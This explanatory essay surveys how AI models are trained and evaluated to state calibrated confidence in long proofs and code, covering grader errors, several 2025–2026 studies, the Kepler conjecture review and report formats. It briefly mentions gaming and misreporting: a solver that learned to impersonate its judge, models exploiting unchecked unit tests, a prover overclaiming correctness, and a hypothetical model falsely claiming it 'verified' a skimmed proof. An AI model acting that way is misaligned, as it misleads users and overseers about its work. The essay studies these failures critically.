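Making the grader stricter changes the error but may not remove it. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a grader that accepts a proof only if all eight separate readings accept it. With the error rates above, this grader would accept 66% of correct proofs. If the readings' errors on flawed proofs were independent, it would accept almost none of those. The best report for a proof with a 20% chance of being correct would then be 13%, which is too low. If every reading missed the same third of flawed proofs, the best report would be 40%, which is too high.

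Grading errors may harm a model's ability much less than its calibration. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports training a model to write code with deliberately corrupted labels. The model's score on the unit tests peaked at 0.892 when 5% of wrong programs passed and 5% of correct ones failed, and at 0.869 when both rates were 30%. These scores come from single training runs, and the paper didn't train the model to state its confidence. But if a model were trained to do so with a Brier reward and the same 30% error rates, its best report would be 30% for a program certain to be wrong and 70% for one certain to be right.

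For real code, the errors are unlikely to be random. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) lists incomplete unit tests among their causes. A model can learn what the tests don't check, just as the solver in the debate experiment learned to impersonate its judge.

### Training a model to grade its own proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of training to informal proofs. Experts scored proofs for competition problems as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), and the researchers trained a verifier to predict the score. Because the verifier could get the score right while inventing errors, they trained another model to check whether the reported errors were real.

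The proof writer was then trained to grade its own proofs. Before this training, it tended to declare them correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. The new reward put 76% of its weight on the verifier's score for the proof. The other 24% was on how closely the writer's own score matched the verifier's, multiplied by the quality of its self-analysis. A proof that the verifier scored 0 therefore earned 0.24 if the writer also scored it 0 and justified that score well, but nothing if the writer scored it 1.

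In the last two rounds, automated labels replaced the experts' labels. The system produced many analyses of each proof and had other runs check any errors those analyses reported. It gave a score of 1 to proofs in which no analysis found a genuine error, and discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. Shao and colleagues report that spot checks agreed well with expert judgement, but give no error rates.

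The model's self-scores became informative. The researchers had the model revise 32 separate proofs for each of 31 olympiad-level problems, then chose the proof with the highest self-score for each problem. The verifier scored these proofs much higher than the average proof. This shows that the model could predict the verifier's scores, which is the ability the reward trained. Experts confirmed many of the best proofs, including complete solutions to 11 of the 12 problems in the 2024 Putnam competition, but this measures the whole search procedure, in which the model could check each candidate 64 times.

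The self-score isn't a probability either. Its reward falls in proportion to its distance from the verifier's score, so it has the same flaw as the distance penalty described earlier. If a proof has a 60% chance of getting a 1 from the verifier and otherwise gets a 0, the writer does best on this part of the reward by claiming 1. Squaring the distance would give the writer a reason to report 0.6, but that would still be the chance of satisfying the verifier rather than the chance that the proof is correct.

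### Training where answers are known

To avoid relying on fallible graders, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems with known answers, then tested whether its calibration carried over. Their hardest mathematical test was BeyondAIME, a set of 100 competition problems at least as difficult as the hardest in the AIME, an American school competition. The ECE reported here is a smoothed version that doesn't require grouping answers into confidence bands.

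| Test | Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondAIME | Correctness only | 36.1% | 0.786 | 0.518 | 0.560 |
| | Brier reward | 39.5% | 0.902 | 0.161 | 0.177 |
| SimpleQA | None | 6.2% | 0.561 | 0.762 | 0.821 |
| | Brier reward | 5.8% | 0.704 | 0.341 | 0.459 |

On BeyondAIME, discrimination clearly improved. A constant forecast of 39.5% would have a Brier score of 0.24, much worse than the model's 0.161.

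Although the model had trained only on mathematics, its ability to rank answers also carried over to SimpleQA's factual questions. Its calibration did not carry over, since an ECE of 0.459 with an accuracy of 5.8% implies a mean confidence of roughly 50%. Saying 6% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.05 instead of 0.341. The calibration error is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.451 but well above Grok-4's 0.307, although Wu and colleagues describe it as on par with both.

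The error also grew with difficulty within mathematics. It was 0.03 on the 2024 AIME (75.5% of problems solved), 0.08 on the 2025 AIME (62.1%) and 0.18 on BeyondAIME (39.5%). This looks like the hard-easy effect, which training seems to have weakened but not removed. A model trained on short, tractable proofs will probably also be overconfident on research problems that it seldom solves.

The researchers also tried reading confidence from the critic, a network that some training methods use to predict how much reward a response will earn. On BeyondAIME, the critic had a lower ECE (0.061) than the stated confidence and a similar AUROC (0.881). On SimpleQA, its AUROC was slightly better than the stated confidence's, at 0.734, but its ECE was much worse, at 0.665. The critic's ranking of answers by confidence again transferred better than its overall level of confidence.

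### Rewarding confidence during the reasoning

A label on the final answer says little about where the reasoning went right or wrong. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, therefore reward a model for how its confidence behaves along the way. Their method is called RLCM. It works as follows:

1. The method cuts the model's reasoning off at several points and makes the model answer immediately, several times at each point.
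2. The share of those answers that are correct measures how promising the reasoning is so far.
3. A probe estimates the same probability from the model's activations.
4. The model earns the usual reward for its final answer, plus a small bonus equal to the probe's average confidence at promising points minus its average at unpromising ones.

The bonus isn't a proper scoring rule, since it would be largest at confidences of 100% and 0%. The calibration comes from the probe, which is trained with a separate logarithmic penalty. The bonus changes only the model whose activations the probe takes as input.

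Wang and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.101 averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. ECE rose to 0.130 with ordinary reinforcement learning and a probe added afterwards, and fell to 0.091 with RLCM. Accuracy was almost the same with both methods. Most of RLCM's advantage over ordinary training therefore comes from avoiding the rise in ECE.

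The main results include no AUROC, but the calibration errors show that RLCM raised confidence on an easy benchmark and lowered it on a hard one. On MATH-500, the easy benchmark, the probe was underconfident. Its mean confidence rose from about 69% with ordinary training to 76% with RLCM, while accuracy was 89% for both. On the 2025 AIME, where the probe was overconfident, mean confidence fell from about 57% to 48%, with accuracy near 37%. The difference in mean confidence between the two benchmarks grew from 12 to 28 points, but the difference in accuracy was over 50 points.

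There is weaker evidence that RLCM helps tell right answers from wrong ones on the same question. When the researchers took a vote among many answers to each question, weighting the votes by confidence raised accuracy from 73.3% to 74.8% for RLCM and from 71.9% to 72.3% for ordinary training.

Wang and colleagues also found that RLCR had a higher ECE than ordinary training, at 0.189. That comparison changes both the reward and how confidence was measured, because RLCR's confidence was a stated number and the other two methods' confidence came from probes. In a fairer test, all versions used probes and differed only in the reward. On the 2025 AIME, ECE was 0.317 with a Brier reward at the end of the reasoning, 0.171 with a Brier reward at intermediate points, and 0.123 with RLCM.

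### Penalising an early answer

Committing to an answer early may make a model's long reasoning misleading, and Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) train against it in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*. They cut the reasoning off at intervals and make the model answer. They call the model prematurely confident if nearly all the answers it gives at the start match its final one.

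In existing models, prematurely confident reasoning had more logical flaws, as counted by another language model. On commonsense questions, it had 0.47 flaws on average, compared with 0.17 for other reasoning. The relative difference was much smaller on graduate-level science (2.78 against 2.50) and multi-step puzzles (1.14 against 1.05), so the paper's description of premature confidence as a strong predictor of flaws fits the commonsense result better than the other two.

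The training reward gives six checkpoints weights from 0.5 at the start to −0.5 at the end, multiplies each weight by the share of forced answers that are correct at that checkpoint, and subtracts the sum from the usual signal. If the forced answers are wrong at the first three checkpoints and right at the last three, the sum is −0.9, so the reward rises by 0.9. If they are right at all six, the sum is zero and the reward doesn't change. A model that solves an easy problem immediately therefore gets a lower reward than one that reaches the same answer gradually.

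Accuracy rose sharply on a hard version of Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. A 3-billion-parameter model solved 61.1% of problems, compared with 19.1% after ordinary training. The share of responses with a reasoning flaw fell from 93.5% to 45.5%. On difficult mathematics problems, single-attempt accuracy rose only from 32.2% to 35.1%.

These results don't show better calibration, because the model never stated a probability and Gai and colleagues didn't compare its confidence with its success rate. They do report a lower premature-confidence score on hard Countdown, −0.298 instead of −0.018. But some of that change must come from the model's higher accuracy, because the score counts matches with the correct answer, and a model that rarely finds the correct answer will score near zero however early it commits to an answer.

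The method also needs known answers during training. The version that compares forced answers with the model's own final answer doesn't need them, but it would be hard to apply to proofs, because a model asked to prove a theorem may output "true" at every checkpoint while its argument changes completely.

### Rating the parts of a long answer

Readers can't tell from a single confidence score which part of a long answer to check. In *LOVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to give a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence of a factual description. The reward combined a logarithmic penalty for the gap between each score and the sentence's factual accuracy with smaller terms for format and informativeness. The training descriptions covered about 6,300 people, places and other subjects that users had asked chatbots about.

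The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct scoring sentences from a fixed text, so it couldn't improve its results by writing safer sentences. Rank correlation is 1 if the scores put the sentences in the same order as their accuracy and 0 if the two are unrelated.

| Test | Brier score, asked directly | Brier score, LoVeC | Rank correlation, asked directly | Rank correlation, LoVeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
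| Held-out subjects | 0.203 | 0.057 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Biographies | 0.212 | 0.085 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| PopQA subjects | 0.188 | 0.113 | 0.18 | 0.63 |

LoVeC improved discrimination at least as much as calibration, including on the two collections not used in training. Fine-tuning without reinforcement learning on the same kind of scored sentences gave rank correlations of 0.51 to 0.56.

LoVeC also tests, on a small scale, training with an imperfect grader. In this version, a copy of the 8-billion-parameter model itself produced the training labels, while GPT-4o judged the final results. The copy's errors evidently didn't ruin the training. But the copy could read web pages about each subject, which made its task much easier than the writer's, and a grader of a new proof usually has no such page to compare it with.

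The steps of a proof also depend on each other, unlike the sentences in a biography, which can be right or wrong separately. Wu and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence in each step of a mathematical solution, using only the label on the final answer. They multiplied the steps' confidences together or took the lowest, and applied the Brier reward to the result.

Suppose a ten-step solution has an 11% chance of being right. If the step confidences are multiplied, the model can assign 80% to every step, which gives the reader no clue about where the error is. If the minimum is used instead, the lowest step confidence must be 11%, so the model has a reason to assign it to the weakest step. GPT-5, given the correct final answers, judged the individual steps on BeyondAIME. The AUROC for steps was 0.617 before training, 0.741 after training with multiplication and 0.788 after training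 with the minimum. For whole solutions, multiplication was slightly better (0.883 against 0.863).

The steps' confidences were still poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.258 for their minimum. Taking the minimum would also ignore how small doubts accumulate over hundreds of steps.

### Learning from how agents' tasks turn out

The outcome of an agent's task may serve as a label for training its confidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* uses this label to train confidence at every step. At each step, the agent states the probability that the whole run will succeed, and after the run each stated probability receives a Brier reward based on the outcome. The agent attempts each task six times, so training compares runs of the same task.

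The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with four variants of the reward.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded | 20% | 19–20% |
| Mean confidence, all steps | 48% | 8–16% |
| ECE, all steps | 0.419 | 0.053–0.115 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.044–0.054 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |

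Most of the improvement in ECE comes from learning the base rate. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful runs, because failed runs last longer. Stating 5.7% at every step would have given a Brier score of 0.054, matching the worst of the four variants. The paper acknowledges this and relies on AUROC as evidence of discrimination. Over the first three steps, where the base rate is 20%, the trained agents had Brier scores of 0.137 to 0.157, slightly better than the 0.161 of a constant forecast.

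The agent mainly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail. It could do so better than chance at its first step, before seeing the result of any action. Among attempts at the same ALFWorld task, it showed no detectable improvement in telling successes from failures. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, AUROC among attempts at the same game rose by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the whole run.

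This training suits work whose result can be learned with reasonable time and effort. A company could label an agent's changes to its codebase by whether engineers later had to reverse them, but checking a long proof might take years. Settled claims are also a biased sample. Experts are more likely to finish checking a proof that looks promising, so a model trained on their verdicts would learn a success rate that is too high for the proofs left unchecked.

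### From cheap claims to expensive ones

A user with a 40-page proof needs to know whether confidence trained on easily verified claims stays calibrated on claims that are longer or take more work to verify. None of these five studies tests this.

| Study | Source of training labels | Tests beyond the training tasks | Longer or costlier to check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Known answers | Harder mathematics, factual questions | No, though the mathematics was harder |
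| Wang and colleagues | Known answers | Code, logic and science questions | No |
| Gai and colleagues | Known answers | Other mathematics competitions | No, and no test of calibration |
| Zhang and colleagues | A copy of the model with web pages | Other subjects, short factual questions | No |
| *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* | Outcomes of runs | New tasks in the same environment | No |

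Wu and colleagues come closest to testing confidence on claims too expensive to verify, because they measured both discrimination and calibration on BeyondAIME, whose problems were harder than most of the training set. But every BeyondAIME answer is a whole number that a program can check immediately. Wang and colleagues varied the limit on reasoning length, and RLCM had the lowest expected calibration error at nearly every limit. However, the limits cut reasoning short, so they tested unfinished work rather than longer arguments.

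Researchers could use Lean to run the missing test of whether calibration learned on short proofs carries over to longer ones. They could train a model on short theorems, rewarding it for stating calibrated confidence just before Lean checks each proof, and then ask for its confidence on theorems whose proofs are ten times as long. Lean would reliably check the proofs in both groups, and matching the groups for success rate would separate the effect of length on calibration from that of difficulty.

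If a model's confidence still ranks new claims well but is too high or too low overall, as in the SimpleQA test, users wouldn't need to label every claim that is expensive to verify. As with HTC, verdicts on a sample of about 100 would be enough to correct most of the error in the model's confidence on the rest. The sample has to be random, and the verdicts have to come from someone stricter than the grader used in training, or the correction will reproduce the grader's mistakes.

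## What an AI should say about work it has not fully checked

Even a perfectly calibrated model has to decide what to tell the user besides a probability. The mathematicians who refereed a proof of the Kepler conjecture faced the same decision. Thomas Hales and his graduate student Sam Ferguson announced the proof in August 1998. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The manuscript was about 250 pages long and came with three gigabytes of code and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees, while most journals use between one and three.

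### What the referees' 99% rested on

In July 2002 the referees of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture reported that they were 99% certain it was sound. They had found no errors, but they couldn't certify it because, as an editor told Hales, they had "run out of energy". They had held seminars for full academic years, reconstructed the thinking behind each step and studied the logic of the programs, but had not read every line of code. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) quotes Jeffrey Lagarias's account of the review, in which every assertion the referees checked in detail turned out to be essentially correct, and they became convinced of "the essential correctness of this proof approach".

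Spot checks alone could not have justified the referees' figure of 99%. If a proof makes 1,000 assertions whose errors are independent, the error rate has to be about 1 in 100,000 for there to be a 99% chance that all of them are correct. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would take about 300,000 checks that found no errors. The referees probably relied more on their understanding of the method and a belief that any errors could be fixed.

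Hales wanted certainty, and in January 2003 he announced a project to write a formal proof, which a large team completed in 2014. The team formalized a rewritten proof that divides space in a different way, so the project did not settle whether the referees had been right. Hales and colleagues state that they can't vouch for the original text or its code. During the project they corrected hundreds of small errors. The most significant error was in the original proof's main estimate. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) describes an incomplete argument that came to light while Hales was preparing the new version.

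The referees were 99% sure of something false if "sound" meant free of errors, but they were right if it meant that the approach would survive repairs. The error was, unexpectedly, in the main estimate, which is part of the written argument they had studied for years. Their stated doubt was about code they had not read line by line.

### One number or a list of checks

A single probability is most useful to someone who has to choose among many claims. A mathematician facing hundreds of machine-written manuscripts can sort them by probability, each reader can apply a threshold that suits their needs, and researchers can score the forecasts once the claims have been checked. But a probability doesn't show what to check next. Suppose a model gives two proofs a 60% chance of being valid. In one, all the doubt concerns a single lemma, while in the other, each of 30 steps has a 98.3% chance of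 holding. An hour's work might settle the first proof, but the second needs a full reading.

Instead of stating a probability, a model can list what it checked and what it did not. It can do this accurately even if it estimates probabilities poorly, because the log of a run records which tests it ran and which files it opened, and the user can compare the list with the log. This suits a coauthor or code reviewer who will continue the checking. But a bare list doesn't show which unchecked steps matter. If a model has checked 20 of 200 steps, the user learns only that 180 remain. The model may also list a step as "checked" when it only reread the step and missed the same flaw again.

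Claim-level confidence gives each part of an answer its own probability. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026) split answers into claims of at most 15 words, had a model assess each claim, and then recalibrated the scores using questions with known answers.

The method's results are mixed. On trivia questions, GPT-4o's ECE was 0.006 with this method and 0.096 with a recalibrated score for the whole answer. But AUROC was lower (0.623 against 0.765) and the Brier score was worse (0.208 against 0.165), so the better-calibrated scores were less informative. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the method's ECE was 0.412, against 0.118 for the whole-answer score. GPT-4o stated false claims fluently and confidently, and the method's scores reflected that confidence. Having another model cross-examine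 the answers reduced the ECE to 0.112.

Those answers were short and factual. The claims in a proof depend on each other, so how their confidence scores are combined matters more. Abbasli and colleagues mostly average the scores, but a proof that needs forty lemmas, each 98% likely to be correct, has only a 45% chance of being valid if the errors are independent.

### Reporting by status

A model can also report what kind of result it has. *EULER* (Ren, 2026) describes a system of cooperating language models that worked on 120 recent conjectures from papers by combinatorics specialists. Each task ended in one of six categories.

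| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Proved | 10 |
| Refuted | 3 |
| Conditional result, proved under stated extra assumptions | 27 |
| Local theorem, proved for a subclass or a finite range | 18 |
| Unresolved | 59 |
| Incorrect conclusion | 3 |

The middle categories hold 45 results, which a system limited to "solved" or "unsolved" would have to discard or overstate. Counting them as solutions would raise its apparent successes from 13 to 58. A reader can also check a status more easily than a probability. If a result is labeled conditional, for example, the reader can find the extra assumption in the text.

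EULER also keeps four separate records of the evidence for each claim, in place of a single "verified" label:

- whether an independent program can reproduce the result;
- whether the formal statement means the same as the original one;
- whether independent reviewers accept the argument;
- whether the parts together imply the whole.

The last of these is easy to overlook. One lemma might show that some colouring of a network has property A, and another that some colouring has property B, although no single colouring has both. Each lemma would pass a check on its own, but a theorem that needs one colouring with both properties would still be unproved.

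Reviewers assigned the final categories, so the study shows that the categories are workable but doesn't show that a model can apply them to its own work. If EULER presented all three incorrect conclusions as full answers, then 13 of the 16 full answers it claimed were right (81%), so even a result labelled "proved" needs a probability.

Reporting by status also depends on a model admitting when it has failed. Huang (2026), in *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, describes one case. The conjecture was that any large finite set of real numbers must produce close to the maximum number of different values when its members are either added or multiplied in pairs. Mathematicians disproved it in 2026, after the model's release. Huang ran GPT-5.5 Pro eight times without web access, asking it to plan a disproof, write it out and review it. Seven of the disproofs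 were correct. In the eighth, the argument was still incomplete after the review, and the model said so clearly and identified the gap.

Huang's instructions probably helped the model be honest about its failure. In the first prompt, Huang asked it to state every remaining gap precisely and judge whether each could be closed, and in the last, to look for errors in its own proof. The prompt for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in First Proof's June test required a complete proof, and the editors mention no admitted gaps in its failures. But the problems were different, and one honest failure can't show how often a model will admit gaps. Huang had also told the model that the theorem was true, so it only had to judge its own argument.

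The failed run also had a much longer review, which took 56,400 reasoning tokens, while the reviews of the seven correct proofs took between 14,000 and 20,600. In this case, the model reasoned for longer when it failed, and it reported the failure honestly rather than with inflated confidence. A model could easily include its token counts in its report, though someone would have to test on many more failures whether they predict anything.

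### Abstaining, with a guarantee

Declining to answer when confidence is below a threshold protects a user who can't check the work and would act on any answer. It suits large numbers of similar claims where a wrong answer has serious consequences. But it also withholds information that some users could use. A mathematician may want a promising draft even if it has only a 30% chance of being right.

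Unlike the other policies, abstention allows a statistical guarantee. In certified deferral, the model answers when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes the question to a person. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) used 200 questions with known answers to look for a threshold above which, with 95% confidence, the error rate would stay within a set limit. Shen tested eleven small open models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, and could certify a threshold for only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set when the limit was 20%, and for none when it was 10%.

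Two of those three certificates depended little on the models' confidence. Qwen2.5-14B was right on 91.8% of the school science questions, so it could have met the 20% error limit by answering all of them, and the certified policy answered 99.8%. Qwen2.5-7B's certificate was similar. Abstention made a substantial difference only on TruthfulQA, where the 14B model was wrong on 21.5% of all questions but on only 14.2% of those it answered when it limited itself to 43.6% of them.

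Recalibrating the scores would not have produced more certificates. Shen proves that any correction that keeps the scores in the same order does not change which sets of answers the model can choose to accept. Certified deferral therefore requires scores that separate correct answers from incorrect ones, and these models' AUROC, which measures that separation, never rose above 0.66.

It also needs claims that someone has determined to be true or false. The table shows how many such claims are needed above the threshold to certify an error limit with 95% confidence, if the threshold is fixed beforehand. Choosing among several thresholds requires more of them.

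| Error limit | Settled claims needed if none is wrong | If five are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 50 |
| 10% | 29 | 103 |
| 5% | 59 | 208 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,049 |

If an expert needs two days to check each proof, establishing a 10% limit on the error rate would take 206 days of work if five of the checked proofs turn out to be wrong. That might be reasonable for a company that handles thousands of proofs a year, but not for one mathematician.

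The settled claims must also be a random sample of the kind of claim the model will face. Shen found that Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence needed almost no correction on the science questions and a large one on TruthfulQA. A certificate based on short proofs therefore wouldn't cover long ones. A valid certificate limits only the average error rate among the claims the model accepts, so it provides no guarantee about any particular proof.

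### A check that others can run

With a formal proof or a test suite, the reader does not have to trust the model's confidence at all. *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, 2024) reports that at least three groups ran every part of that proof. The main part takes about five hours on a laptop, and the hardest calculation takes about 5,000 processor hours. The team also kept the theorem's formal statement simple enough for outsiders to read. The statement is that a ball of radius r contains at most πr³/√18 centres of unit spheres, plus an error that grows no faster than r².

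The formal proof took about 20 years of work, as Hales had estimated at the start. AI has since made formal proofs far less laborious, but the agents that tried to formalize research-level theorems in TCSAlgBench proved none of them, and a formal check covers only the formal statement. This policy makes most sense when many people will build on a result, because one laborious check then replaces many partial ones.

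Refutations are easier to check. EULER disproved a conjecture about sequences in finite groups by finding a counterexample. Its first program wrongly merged repeated elements, but a routine test caught the mistake. After the corrected program found the counterexample, a second program confirmed it and a person checked it against each condition in the original statement. Because these checks tested the counterexample itself, nobody needed to know how reliable the search had been.

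### What developers ask of their models

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. One of the values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another is care, which includes doing work people can rely on.

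Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks for calibrated uncertainty. It also asks Claude to be honest about what it did and didn't do and how confident it is in its conclusions.

These general duties apply to work too long to check, though they weren't written specifically for it. A model that skims a 40-page proof and reports that it "verified" the proof has broken both companies' rules, even if the proof is correct, because it has misdescribed what it did. The duties don't specify whether the model should give a probability, a list or a status.

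Worked examples could fill that gap. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A useful hard case would be a user who asks for a plain yes or no about a proof the model has only partly checked. A Spec passage that Mowshowitz quotes supports saying more than "yes", since it tells the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information and overlooked consequences.

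### A report on a 40-page proof

The four policies are compatible, and a short report can include most of what each offers. Here is an example of such a report for an invented proof with 21 lemmas.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Status | Complete argument, no formal proof |
| Chance that the proof is valid, apart from minor slips | 50% |
| Chance that the theorem is true | 85% |
| Basis | Experts found 30% of 120 similar proofs valid. One full reading of this proof found no fatal error. Such readings pass 95% of valid proofs and 40% of flawed ones. |
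| Checked in detail | Lemmas 1 to 9, the final deduction, and both cited theorems against their sources |
| Read once only | Lemmas 10 to 21 |
| Weakest step | Lemma 14, on page 23, uses a bound that must hold for every n. The proof asserts this without an argument. Chance that it holds: 70%. |
| Cheapest next check | One hour of a specialist's time on that bound. If it holds, the chance that the proof is valid rises to 72%. If it fails, the proof fails as written. |

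These figures are consistent. With a base rate of 30% and those error rates, a proof that passes one reading has a 50% chance of being valid. The estimates that would follow the next check's two possible results average to the current one (0.70 × 72% + 0.30 × 0% ≈ 50%), as the rule from Christiano and colleagues requires. The 85% estimate for the theorem assumes a 70% chance that it is true even if this proof fails.

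The last row may be the most valuable to the user. Suppose the user is a specialist who planned to spend 16 hours reading the whole proof, including one hour on Lemma 14. Reading Lemma 14 first would make the other 15 hours unnecessary three times in ten, saving 4.5 hours on average.

The basis row is the hardest to fill in honestly, because few models have a record of 120 settled proofs of the same kind. A model without such a record should call its 50% a judgement rather than a measured rate, and the user should rely more on the rows about what the model checked.

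Readers may not respond to such a report as its designer hopes. The 99% verdict on the Kepler proof got three responses. The *Annals* published the proof, with a policy that its referees might not check computer calculations line by line. Hales set out to remove the remaining doubt. The mathematician Pierre Deligne, who disapproved of computer-aided proofs, said he believed a proof if he understood it, and no probability can meet that standard.

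Abbasli and colleagues did not test whether claim-level scores help people make better decisions. Naming a weakest step could do harm if readers check that step and neglect the others. In the Kepler proof, the worst known error lay outside the part the referees had flagged. Researchers could measure this risk by giving referees proofs with planted errors, some in the step the report names and some elsewhere, and comparing how many they find with and without the report.
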